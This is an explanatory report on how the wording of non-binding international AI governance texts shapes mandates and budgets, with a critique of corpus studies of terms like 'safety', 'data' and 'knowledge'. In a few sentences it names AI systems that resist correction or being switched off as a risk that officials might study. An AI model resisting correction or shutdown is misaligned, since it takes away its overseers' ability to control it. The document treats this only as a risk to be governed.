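# How the wording of international texts shapes which AI risks get governed

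## How can the wording of a non-binding text affect which risks get governed?

International AI governance is the effort by governments to agree on how people should build and use artificial intelligence. So far it has produced mostly texts. Since 2018 the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a group of mainly wealthy democracies that coordinates economic policy), the G7 and G20 groups of large economies, and a series of AI summits have issued dozens of declarations, principles and recommendations. The central word in these texts has kept changing. Governments have described AI as a matter of data, trust, safety, security, knowledge and, in 2026, control.

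Officials read these texts, quote them and sometimes set up offices based on them, even though hardly any are legally binding and a government that ignores a declaration breaks no law. There is a serious argument that the choice of words determines which risks those offices examine and which ones nobody does. There is an equally serious argument that powerful states and dramatic events drive both the wording and the creation of the offices. The argument about wording needs a mechanism by which a phrase without legal force could change what officials do in their daily work.

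### Who writes the texts, and whom they can oblige

Sengupta reports in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (2026) that the human rights group Global Partners Digital had counted more than 50 international initiatives on AI governance by October 2023, nearly a quarter of them inside the UN system. Only one of them, an advisory body to the Secretary-General, was a new UN entity. A few bodies write most of the texts that later drafters build on, and these bodies differ greatly in whom they can bind.

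| Body | Whom it can oblige | Main output on AI |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly (193 states) | The UN's own staff and budget; it can only recommend things to states | Resolutions since 2024, including the one that set up a scientific panel |
| UN Security Council (15 states) | All UN members, when it takes a decision under the UN Charter; any of five permanent members can veto | Debates since 2023 |
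| OECD | Its members, but only through Decisions | AI Principles, a Recommendation (2019) |
| G7 and G20 | Nobody; leaders make political promises | Hiroshima principles and code of conduct (G7, 2023); endorsement of the OECD principles (G20, 2019) |
| UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency | Members owe reports on what they have done, and no more | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) |
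| Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states | States that ratify its treaties | Framework Convention on AI (2024) |
| AI summits | Nobody; the host invites and drafts | Declarations from Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) |

The OECD Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which the OECD describes as political commitments that members will do their best to carry out. The AI Principles are a Recommendation.

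The one treaty on the list has not yet taken effect. The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024, and five signatories must ratify it before it enters into force. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026.

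Nearly everything else is soft law, that is, international texts in which states make commitments without binding themselves legally. States choose soft law because it is quicker to negotiate than a treaty, requires them to give up less sovereignty, and lets them commit to a direction while they are still unsure what the technology will do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) argues against relying on it because many of the existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles, while developers of advanced AI face less oversight than firms in other high-risk sectors. The paper calls for a treaty with compulsory audits above a fixed amount of computing power.

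A General Assembly resolution is non-binding for member states, but it does bind the UN's own staff. The Assembly can tell the Secretary-General to convene a meeting, recruit a panel or write a report every year, and it controls the regular budget that pays for this work.

### Frames and mandates

The question is whether the way people describe a problem affects the task that somebody then receives, so the description and the task need separate names.

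The usual definition of framing comes from the American communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing* (Entman, 1993), to frame an issue is to pick out certain parts of it and make them "more salient" (easier to notice and remember) than the rest, so as to promote one definition of the problem, one account of its cause, one moral judgement or one remedy. His example was American journalists during the Cold War, who singled out certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the source, condemned them, and commended American support for the other side. With AI, talking about data draws attention to the companies that collect it and makes privacy law look like the remedy. Talking about loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system) draws attention to the developers of the most capable models, and makes testing, or limits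 on what developers may build, look like the remedy.

A mandate is a task that states formally give to a body, along with at least one of staff, money, a duty to report or a legal power. The United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) uses the word more loosely, for any request or directive for action that an intergovernmental organ addresses to the Secretariat or another entity. Under that definition, a single sentence can create a mandate. The stricter definition is useful because states often request work without providing new resources for it. By the UN's own count, more than 15 per cent of General Assembly resolutions in 2024 called for new activities "within existing resources", over four times the share in 2000.

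Anyone can produce a frame for nothing. Mandates leave traces, such as a budget line or a due date, and that makes them much easier to check. (UN editors police something close to this distinction. In guidance for delegations, the United Nations (2018) editing staff explain that they will correct any sentence in which a resolution "requested" something, because the Assembly does the requesting.)

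### Four ways a word could matter

When negotiators settle on a word, they single out some harms as the problem and leave out others. Entman thought the omissions could matter as much as the inclusions. His best-known evidence is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described the safe option as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but 22 per cent did when they described the same option as letting 400 people die.

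This may not carry over to diplomacy. Those were individuals answering a hypothetical question, whereas a delegate has instructions from the capital and colleagues who check the wording closely. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone. Another of his cases is closer to diplomacy. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American political elites argued over two remedies, war soon or sanctions first and probably war later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside the frame, so journalists gave it little space, it won few supporters, and officials felt no pressure to consider other options.

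The wording of a draft can affect which risks the final text covers without changing anyone's mind, because delegates mostly amend the paragraphs in front of them. If a draft covers bias, privacy and transparency, a delegate who wants a paragraph about AI systems that resist correction has to open a new subject and persuade everyone else that it belongs.

Word choice can also affect which existing officials handle an issue, because governments divide their work by subject. A foreign ministry that receives an invitation to talk about data will pass it to the privacy regulator or the digital ministry. If the subject is security, the interior or defence ministry will want to attend. Governments have put most international AI work into existing bodies, so this sorting probably matters more than it would if each new term led to a new institution.

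Securitisation is the extreme case. In this theory, set out in 1998 by the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, a political actor presents something as an existential threat to a thing people value. If an audience accepts the description, exceptional measures then seem justified. Buzan and his colleagues treated this as a speech act, an utterance that performs a deed, as when a person names a ship by pronouncing its name. E-International Relations, an open-access publisher, quotes them as writing that "by saying the words, something is done". Whether the threat is real is a separate question. Stritzel (2007) described the theory as both important and controversial, with much theoretical work still to do.

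Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, examined 25 American texts on AI from government, technical organisations and the press. They separated threat language (a named adversary, urgency, exceptional measures) from risk language (diffuse future harm, precaution, ordinary regulation), then counted how often the codes for each overlapped with those for regulation and security. Regulation overlapped with risk 66 times and with threat 7 times, while security overlapped with risk 145 times and with threat 90 times. Risk was about three times as common as threat across the whole collection, which explains some of the gap for regulation but not a ratio of more than nine to one.

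The word and the remedy seem to be linked, at least in those texts, but the counts cannot show which influences the other. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concluded that a government department's language appears to depend on its type of institution and its job. That would mean the existing task shapes the choice of word, rather than the reverse.

Limits on what a new body may do are easier to trace, because diplomats write them down. A scope clause sets out what a text covers and what it leaves out. The Southeast Asian states of ASEAN, for instance, confined their 2024 guide on AI governance to commercial and non-military uses. At the UN, negotiators extended a similar limit over successive drafts of a resolution. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted on 26 August 2025, created a 40-member Independent International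 Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In the second draft, which the United Nations (2025) published under the same title, "non-military" applied only to the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states had promised the panel. In the third United Nations draft, negotiators applied it to the resolution itself, which now "focuses on" the non-military domain. The fourth United Nations draft, of 17 July, extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the Assembly adopted that version.

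Whoever pushed for those changes evidently thought the wording would matter. It is less clear how tightly it constrains the panel. The clause is in the preamble, the unnumbered opening where states give their reasons, while the panel's tasks come later, in the numbered paragraphs. Much of the difficult material is also dual-use. The same model can find flaws in a hospital's software and in an air force's, and somebody will have to decide whether a chapter about that counts as "artificial intelligence for military purposes".

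Wording also spreads through copying. Negotiators reuse "agreed language", wording that states have already accepted in an earlier text, because it needs no new bargaining. According to *The Importance of Consensus at the UN*, by C-Fam, an advocacy group that lobbies there, the General Assembly adopts over 350 resolutions a year, roughly 80 per cent of them by consensus, and diplomats then treat the wording of a consensus text as unobjectionable. A state that dislikes a paragraph can prevent this by entering a reservation on it. UN staff also encourage reuse. The editors tell delegates to download the last adopted version of a resolution and edit it to produce the new one. In *Drafting of General Assembly Resolutions on Budgetary Matters*, a 2022 briefing, the UN budget official Unis Valencia Williams advised delegates that a proposal may pass more easily if it uses text they have approved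 before. A phrase that one delegation wrote in a hurry can therefore keep appearing in new resolutions after that delegation's government has left office.

Copying reaches the money too. UN offices justify their budget requests by citing the resolutions that gave them the work, and in the 2026 budget documents they cited nearly 4,000 such sources. Under rule 153 of the Assembly's procedure, delegates may not vote on a resolution that will cost money until the Fifth Committee, which handles the budget, has examined the expense. Williams showed delegates how much can turn on phrasing at this point. In December 2021 the Assembly decided that the 2022 budget should assume a vacancy rate of 10 per cent among professional staff; that is specific, and the Secretariat must carry it out. In the same resolution it asked the Secretary-General to "continue to strengthen internal controls". That request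 has no budgetary implications, and staff fit it in around what they already do. (Small verbs matter as well. If the Assembly "takes note" of a report, it is being neutral. If it takes note of a single paragraph, it may be signalling that it disagrees.)

### Why vague words win signatures

Negotiators often choose vague wording on purpose, so that two governments that disagree about what a phrase requires can both sign it, each with its own reading. Political scientists call this strategic ambiguity, and UN editors, who call it "constructive ambiguity", offer to preserve "the desired level of vagueness" in all six official languages.

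*Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations* (Qiu and Cheng, 2026) describes how drafters can turn a verb into a noun and so leave out who is supposed to act. In the panel resolution, for example, the Assembly listed the "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems among the topics for the Global Dialogue, without saying who oversees whom or what happens if they fail to. States that plan to license AI models and states that leave oversight to companies can both agree to this wording. Qiu and Cheng judge that such wording produces surface agreement but makes enforcement harder later.

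Treaty drafters can do the same thing more openly. Parties to the Council of Europe convention have to address the risks from private companies' AI, but each may choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, while the EU has declared that it will rely on its own AI Act. Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

Vague wording can keep a request out of the budget. Williams noted that delegates sometimes choose non-prescriptive language because it lets them make a request without budgetary implications, or because nothing firmer would get consensus. Leaving out the actor, the quantity and the date makes a sentence easier to agree on, but it also leaves budget staff with nothing to cost. Since 2026, the UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026)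 has let sponsors of a new mandate ask the Secretariat for an indication of its cost, which may at least make the choice of wording more conscious.

Officials have to decide what vague wording means. Williams warned that the Secretariat may interpret unclear language differently from how member states intended it. A broad term for AI risks can win almost every signature but leave a body with no specific task. It can also let whoever runs the body choose which risks to address, in which case the term explains very little about the body's work.

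### From a phrase to a budget: an illustration

The UN panel illustrates how a word, a forum, a task and a budget might be connected. It cannot show that the wording caused the rest, because many of the same governments were involved at every step.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. In March 2024 American diplomats used the same three adjectives in a UN General Assembly resolution on AI for sustainable development, which its sponsors limited to non-military systems. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution that listed "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as the first topic for the new Global Dialogue. Member states had already agreed to this wording by then, and the resolution passed without a vote.

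The forum matches the description. The Assembly tasked the Dialogue with helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and with closing digital divides. It scheduled the 2026 meeting in Geneva alongside the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit and the 2027 meeting in New York alongside a forum on science and technology for the same goals, but neither alongside a disarmament meeting.

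The panel must produce one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and draws on existing research. It then presents the report at the Dialogue, which lasts up to two days. The July draft had also provided for intergovernmental negotiations on a declaration. The adopted text replaced the negotiations with "consultations" and the declaration with "common understandings on priority areas".

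Under the budget paragraph, the Secretary-General is to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", and donors may add voluntary contributions if they make them public. In the session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether either body continues.

This is a mandate in the strict sense, because the panel has a duty to report, but it is a weak one. Its verbs weaken it further by limiting the panel to synthesizing existing research. The panel cannot, for example, test whether a new model would resist being switched off, so it can describe that risk only after someone else has funded a study of it. A duty to report also does not guarantee readers. Nearly 65 per cent of the reports that the UN Secretariat published in 2024 had fewer than 2,000 downloads.

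### What one would have to observe

If the wording of a non-binding text influences an institution's mandate, the wording should come before the mandate. Checking this requires the dates of drafts and internal decisions as well as published texts, because a ministry that has already decided to open an office can arrange for a declaration to welcome it. Even when the wording does come first, the order alone proves little, because an alarming event could prompt first the new wording and then, independently, the new office.

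If the wording has an effect, a body's work should also stay within the word's limits. This can be tested with risks that the body has the expertise to handle but its founding text leaves out. The wording constrains the staff if they turn such work away and cite the clause, but not if they take it on anyway. For the UN panel, the test is what its members do when the best evidence about a danger comes from a military use of AI. Silence alone would be ambiguous, since a panel might also avoid a subject because its members know nothing about it or because covering it would annoy governments.

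Finally, after a body takes a new name or remit, its budget, job advertisements and published tests should shift to match the new wording. It counts against the claim if the body runs the same tests under its new name, or if its work had already shifted before the name changed. This requirement is harder to meet than having the dates in the right order, and it is probably more informative, because the staff, country and technology stay roughly constant while the wording changes. The best evidence would be a matched pair of offices, one renamed and one not, followed over the same months.

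## What do corpus studies of AI policy texts find, and what can they prove?

Researchers have so far studied the texts much more than the offices. They collect documents into a corpus, count and compare the words or sort passages by theme, and infer what the drafters cared about. The results bear on two steps in the argument about wording, namely which risks the texts name and whether governments that use the same word mean the same thing by it. Both are harder to establish than word counts make them seem.

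### What the early studies found

The oldest method is hand coding. A researcher reads every document, labels each passage by topic, such as "privacy" or "fairness", and counts the documents with each label. In 2019 Jobin, Ienca and Vayena did this for more than 80 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Five principles appeared in more than half of them: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. A year later Fjeld and colleagues sorted a smaller collection into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination was the most common, and safety was a separate theme.

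Jobin's team counted safety under non-maleficence, so the apparent emergence of safety between the two studies may only reflect a change in labels.

By 2024 the collections had grown too large for this kind of reading. *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) started from 730 candidate documents and kept 436, excluding those that the researchers could not open, that were not in English, or that were legally binding. Several of the researchers independently judged a tenth of the candidates to check whether they would make the same choices. Their agreement was 0.71 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

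The researchers then used topic modelling, a family of software techniques for finding themes in texts. Their program cut the texts into segments of about 40 words and grouped the segments that shared vocabulary, and the researchers named the groups. They found three broad strands: technical writing, regulation, and innovation and business. "Artificial general intelligence", the usual term for a system that could match people at most tasks, occurred in only about 7 per cent of the documents.

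Software also makes mistakes that no reader would. The program threw away every word shorter than three letters, and so it deleted "AI". (The team says so openly.) A less obvious problem is that the answer depends on the search terms. Gornet and colleagues give three figures for how many of their documents deal with fairness:

- 72 per cent, if a document counts because it contains "fair" or "fairness"
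- 48 per cent, if the search terms are "fairness", "algorithmic fairness" and "bias"
- about 18 per cent, if the search terms are the ones that Jobin's team had used for justice and fairness

All three describe the same 436 documents. To show that a principle has become more or less prominent, researchers have to keep the word list the same, and the studies mostly use different ones.

### How "safety" came top

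Qiu and Cheng make the boldest claim about safety. They counted words in 47 international documents issued up to 2024, most of them soft law. They left out the EU AI Act because it was much longer than the rest.

They started with a keyword comparison, in which software compares how often each word occurs in the policy texts and in a reference corpus, in this case a large collection of contemporary American English. If "stakeholders" made up 200 of every 100,000 words in the policy texts but only 2 of every 100,000 in ordinary English, it would score very high, whereas "the" would score close to zero because it is about equally common in both.

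"Security" occurs in 38 of the 47 documents and "safety" in 36. Qiu and Cheng then grouped related words under principles and ranked the principles by total occurrences. The nine words in their safety group (safe, safety, secure, security, protect, protection, prevent, prevention and integrity) occur 2,410 times in total, which put safety first of ten principles, ahead of human-centricity and fairness. Privacy came seventh, and transparency, the most common principle in Jobin's study, came ninth.

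Counting the word "protection" toward safety is a problem. Qiu and Cheng also looked at collocation, meaning which words appear near a given word more often than chance would produce. Around "protection" they found mainly "data", "privacy", "personal" and "consumer". So every promise of data protection raises the score for safety, even though privacy is a separate principle that ranks lower. "Prevent" has a similar weakness, since it can appear in a promise to prevent discrimination.

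Their totals allow a rough check on how much this matters. The word "human", the core of the second-ranked group, human-centricity, occurs 1,686 times, so the safety group can lead by at most 724 occurrences. If a little over three in ten of the safety words were about data protection or some other neighbouring subject, human-centricity would rank first. That seems quite possible, given how often European documents in particular use the phrase "data protection".

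Qiu and Cheng checked the nine words in context and judged that all of them belong to the idea of safety. That is defensible if safety means protecting people from any harm, but it doesn't show whether governments had turned their attention to AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended.

Even the word "safety" on its own often has a routine engineering meaning. It occurs most often in technical standards, and the word most closely associated with it is "function". (A safety function is something like the mechanism that stops a press when a hand gets too near.) The word most closely associated with "security" is "national". Words about control are also common, but "oversight" in these texts mostly means that a person reviews a system's decision afterwards. A text can therefore mention human oversight many times without addressing the possibility that a system might resist it.

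### Did "safety" really rise?

Qiu and Cheng compare their ranking with the early studies and infer that texts now discuss safety more than they used to. They may well be right, but the comparison is poor evidence. Jobin's team counted the documents that contained each principle, whereas Qiu and Cheng ranked principles by how often the words occur, so one long technical standard can push a principle up their list. Their reference corpus can't show the change either, because it consists of general English rather than older AI documents. Compared with general English, "ensure", "framework" and "stakeholders" also come out as keywords, as they probably would for international texts on any subject.

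A better design would follow dated texts from the same institution year by year. In 2024 Gornet and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet tracked AI ethics documents over time. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) applies this kind of design to a company, tracing the phrases around "safety" in OpenAI's web articles and publications. In 2019 the typical phrase was "safety gym environment", after a software platform for testing AI agents. Between 2020 and 2022 phrases such as "safety bounty" and "safety incident" joined it. In 2023 and 2024 use of the word jumped fivefold, and it appeared alongside "risk" and "committee". A plain frequency count would have recorded the jump but missed the shift in subject from a laboratory tool to corporate governance.

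The closest equivalent for international bodies is *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 13 documents published between 2018 and 2025 by the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. It used a topic modelling program called BERTopic, which turns each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning and then groups sentences with similar numbers. In the EU documents, the topics moved from ethics and trustworthiness in the early guidelines to risk classification, compliance and enforcement in the later texts, and accountability became less prominent.

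They call this a regulatory turn. Some of it is surely real, since the EU did pass a law. But the comparison sets ethics guidelines from 2019 beside a statute from 2024 and guidance on applying it, and statutes contain language about compliance because of the type of document they are. Separating a change in thinking from a change in document type would require a series of texts of the same type. The summit declarations, each negotiated for much the same purpose, come closer to that than anything in the academic corpora.

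### One word, different objects

Some corpus studies claim that governments use "safety" to mean different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tested this with official texts from the EU, the United States and China, published between 2023 and 2025. They built semantic networks, which are maps that show words as points and draw lines between those that often occur together.

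A program slides a window of 15 words along the text and notes which words fall inside it together. The score for a pair of words is their normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of all windows that contain the word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 if the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they appear only together.

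In the American texts, for example, the published counts imply about 2,000 windows, of which 280, or 14 per cent, contain "safety". "Robustness" appears in 15 windows. By chance, about two of those would also contain "safety", but 14 do, nearly seven times as many. The formula converts that ratio into a score of 0.383, the highest for any word paired with "safety" in the American texts.

| Texts | Highest-scoring companion of "safety" | NPMI | Windows shared with "safety", out of all the companion's windows | How often the companion occurs |
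|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health | 0.517 | 715 of 975 | 83 times |
| United States | robustness | 0.383 | 14 of 15 | once |
| China | stability (*wending*) | 0.242 | 128 of 135 | at least 9 times |

Guo and Zhang conclude from this that the EU treats AI as a product that must not injure anyone, the United States as an engineered system that must perform reliably, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability": officials can agree on every principle in each other's documents and cooperation will still fail, because the shared word triggers different procedures in each place.

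The evidence for the three cases is very unequal. Each occurrence of a word is counted in 15 windows, so the 15 windows for "robustness" imply that it occurs exactly once in the American texts. The same is true of "reliability", the second-ranked word. A finding about how the United States understands AI safety therefore seems to rest on a sentence or two. The word "safety" appears only 26 times in the American collection, compared with 154 times in the European one.

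The score also ranks rare words higher if they seldom appear without their partner. In raw counts, "harm" appears with "safety" in 147 windows of the American texts, more than ten times as many as "robustness" does. An American concept of safety built around harm would be much closer to the European one.

Guo and Zhang chose a window of 15 words because that is about the length of a complicated clause. Putting their published counts back into the formula gives roughly 7,400 windows for the European collection and 6,200 for the Chinese one. But the AI Act alone, which is in the European collection, runs to tens of thousands of words, so the program must have discarded most of the words before it slid the window along. A window would then cover much more text than a clause, and two words that share one may have little to do with each other.

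The European result is the most reliable, since "health" occurs 83 times and nearly three-quarters of the text windows around it also contain "safety". Much of this overlap probably comes from a single stock phrase about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which recurs throughout the AI Act. Drafters took the phrase from product regulation, so it is still a fair sign that the law grew out of that tradition.

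For China, the comparison is uneven because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. A fair test would merge the two English words as well. The procedures that appear around *anquan*, such as grading systems by risk and filing them with the authorities, still differ from the European ones. Guo and Zhang found a similar contrast when they ranked words by eigenvector centrality, which is higher for words linked to other well-linked words. The top words in the EU texts concerned conformity assessment (the check a product must pass before sale) and the notified bodies that carry it out, while those in the Chinese texts concerned generated content and its labelling.

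Golpayegani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about international bodies, which they sum up as "same terminology, different values", with "trustworthy" and "human-centric" as examples. Their data show that the bodies differ in what they write about. BERTopic produced 100 topics from the EU documents and 58 from the others, with only 26 in common. Some of that gap must come from length and genre, and eight of the 13 documents are from the EU. The researchers offer the claim about values as an interpretation in their discussion, and neither of their methods measures values.

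The study's hand coding is limited too. One legal researcher coded six of the 13 documents, so nobody could check whether a second reader would have agreed. The method description lists a UN report among the six, but the results table has the Council of Europe convention instead. These problems don't make the idea wrong, but the legal procedures that each term triggers support it better than the word counts do.

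A government may also use different vocabulary in different forums. In *Framing AI at the UN*, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) conclude that China presents AI mainly as a tool for development. They hand-coded 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the United Nations in 2024 and 2025. Of the pairings between AI and another theme in the same passage, 40 per cent were with development, 29 per cent with governance and 13 per cent with security.

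But development accounts for about a third of all the coded passages from Chinese diplomats, so its 40 per cent share of those on AI is only a little above normal. Governance makes up less than 8 per cent of the passages overall, and its share of those on AI is nearly four times that. Security has little more than half its usual share. The speeches therefore stand out for treating AI as something that needs rules, and for linking it to security less than most subjects. The same government can tie AI to social stability in a domestic regulation and to development in a UN speech in the same year, presumably because the audiences differ.

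### Language models as readers

Hand coding is slow and word counts miss meaning, so several teams now use language models to label the documents. The largest such project is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The MIT AI Governance Map* (2026), which covers more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from AGORA, an archive run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The model scores each document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 kinds of risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) explains that a document needs clear, specific references and several sentences of description to count as covering a risk well. This improves on word counts because it separates risks a document lists in passing from those it deals with.

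CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes an earlier round in which the three best-covered risks were governance failure, attacks on AI systems, and lack of transparency. The three least covered were the welfare and rights of AI systems, risks from interactions among many AI agents, and the devaluation of human effort.

Before that round, the team had compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, a small test for a tool that then classified more than 950. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to find coverage where there is little, and that most of the documents are American, many of them proposals that never became law. The map therefore shows what American legislators write about, and international bodies may have quite different gaps.

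*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to classify 883 AGORA documents. The two models disagreed mainly over whether a document belonged under safety and security or under national security. The criteria for national security mentioned state-sponsored threats and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a bill about hackers and power stations could reasonably go in either group. The disagreement probably comes from an ambiguity in the policy language that human coders would likely have run into too.

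### From words to conduct

Corpus studies measure attention fairly well. If a subject rarely appears in a set of documents, the drafters either paid it little attention or could not agree to mention it. These studies can also show which subjects drafters tend to mention together, but not what caused the wording. *Decoding Global AI Governance* (Silva, 2025) compared regulatory documents from over 60 countries and found that many resemble the EU's. Those governments may have copied the EU, responded to the same problem or followed the same advisers, and a measure of similarity would give the same result in each case.

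A policy text does not show whether anyone carried it out. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), on the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, warns that such documents often promise more than governments can deliver in the near term. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, tried to allow for this by scoring 21 governance instruments against 29 kinds of risk. An instrument got 1 point for mentioning a risk, 2 for including measures against it and 3 if it also provided for enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Only one person did the scoring, and even a 3 means only that the text provides for enforcement.

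None of these studies connects the wording of AI texts to a budget, a staff list or a mandate. A researcher could do this at least for the UN, where offices cite the resolutions that justify each funding request, by comparing the verbs and nouns in those resolutions with the sums that followed to see whether some words reliably lead to funding.

The closest work, Kirton and Rapson's *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* (2020), covers every subject the G20 deals with. It examines 277 commitments that G20 leaders made between 2008 and 2018. Analysts had scored each member on each commitment, giving +1 for full compliance, 0 for work in progress and −1 for none. These scores, more than 5,400 in all, let Kirton and Rapson test whether the wording of a commitment was associated with compliance.

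It did, to a modest degree. Promises with strong verbs, such as "pledge", had about 12 per cent higher compliance than those with weak ones, such as "support" or "urge". The sheer number of words in a summit's documents made no significant difference, which is awkward for anyone who treats word counts as a sign of commitment. Promises that named a date had 15 per cent lower compliance, most likely because a missed deadline is easy to see. (By that measure, vague promises look better kept than precise ones.)

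The strong verb may not itself have any effect, since leaders may save "pledge" for things they already intend to do. Kirton and Rapson advise caution about inferring cause, and their full model explained about 7 per cent of the variation.

*AI for global governance* (Rapson and Kirton, 2024), a larger follow-up, explained little more of the variation in compliance. It used 5,994 compliance scores for the G7 and 7,940 for the G20. In the G20, strong wording again went with better compliance, as did holding a ministerial meeting on the subject. Members complied less with promises that named a sum of money. In the G7, members were somewhat more likely to keep a promise if the group had set up a body of officials for that subject, which may mean that the body helps or that members set up bodies for what they care about. All the features combined, including wording, meetings and economic conditions,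 explained 7.3 per cent of the variation in the G7 and 8.3 per cent in the G20.

The same method could in principle work for AI. At their 2024 summit in Apulia, G7 leaders promised to work towards AI that "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work". The G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) gives Canada full marks for this and France a 0, which means partial compliance. But *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* (Scott, 2026) counts 332 G7 commitments on all digital subjects, of which the group has assessed only 22. That is too few to separate the effect of a verb from the politics of the year in which leaders chose it.

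## What did "data" and "knowledge" put on the agenda?

Governments negotiated about the internet long before they negotiated about AI, and in those earlier texts they often wrote "knowledge" where they would now write "data". Jovan Kurbalija, who heads Diplo, a foundation that trains diplomats in digital policy, thinks the change was a mistake. In the talk transcribed in Digital Watch's *Book launch* (2025), he described the old summit documents as "full of knowledge, knowledge, knowledge" and today's as "full of data, no knowledge", even though "AI is about knowledge". He is nearly right about the old documents but exaggerates about today's. It is more useful to compare the bodies that governments set up under each word.

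### "Knowledge" at the World Summit on the Information Society

The UN held the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The WSIS *Declaration of Principles* (2003), which governments adopted in Geneva, contains the word "knowledge" 18 times, including twice in headings, and "data" once, in a sentence about cybersecurity.

The governments mostly used "knowledge" to mean something that people in rich countries already had and others ought to get. Under the heading "Access to information and knowledge" they called for stronger libraries and archives, open access to scientific publishing, and more awareness of free and open-source software. In other paragraphs they linked the word to literacy and authors' rights. They ended with the hope of "a true knowledge society".

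UNESCO adopted that last phrase. Its 2005 world report, *Towards Knowledge Societies*, treated the information society as mainly a matter of technology, and knowledge societies, in the plural, as a matter of education, culture and free expression as well. *UNESCO's Road Toward Knowledge Societies* (2007) interprets the report as an attempt by an organisation that is itself part of the "development machine" to offer an alternative to the usual talk of an information society and a knowledge-based economy.

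The practical result was modest. Governments divided the follow-up to the summit into eleven "action lines", headings under which UN agencies hold meetings and report on progress. Teleanu's *WSIS Backgrounder* (2024) shows that UNESCO became the lead agency for access to information and knowledge, cultural and linguistic diversity, media, and ethics. This role counts as a mandate because it comes with reporting, but it brought little money. All the governments had written about money was that they recognised "the will expressed by some" to create a voluntary Digital Solidarity Fund. That fund had failed by 2009, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025*, a review by DENIC, the registry for German web addresses.

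The Declaration also allows a small comparison between a general commitment and a specific request. The governments wrote that they "strive to promote" universal access to scientific knowledge. For the management of the internet, they asked the Secretary-General to set up a working group and to have proposals ready by 2005. The working group led to the Internet Governance Forum, which has met every year since 2006 and was made permanent by the General Assembly in December 2025.

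A dispute between governments explains the difference better than the firmer verb does. They were arguing at the time over American influence on the internet's address system, and a working group let them postpone the argument. There was no similar dispute over knowledge, so there was less need for a forum to discuss it.

### How "data" became the main object

International rules about data are older than the summit. The OECD adopted guidelines on privacy and cross-border flows of personal data in 1980. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and Bovarini, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Data Governance for Development*, describe how it influenced privacy law far outside Europe. They contrast it with the approaches of the United States, which has separate privacy laws for sectors such as health and finance, and China, which treats data as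 a strategic resource and tightly controls what leaves the country.

"Data" moved from specialised privacy texts into the general ones, rather than replacing "knowledge" everywhere at the same time. By the time it reached the general texts, many governments already had data protection authorities with staff, statutes and often the power to fine, whereas the institutions behind "knowledge" were UNESCO and a set of annual meetings.

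The first big slogan, "data free flow with trust", came from Japan. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe proposed it at Davos in January 2019, and the G20 leaders put it into their Osaka declaration that June. Japan and the United States could read it as a promise to keep data moving, while the EU could read it as confirmation that personal data should leave only for places with adequate protection. Even so, India, Indonesia and South Africa stayed out of a separate declaration on the digital economy that accompanied the summit. "Knowledge" appears in the leaders' declaration as the last item in a list of things that cross borders: "data, information, ideas and knowledge".

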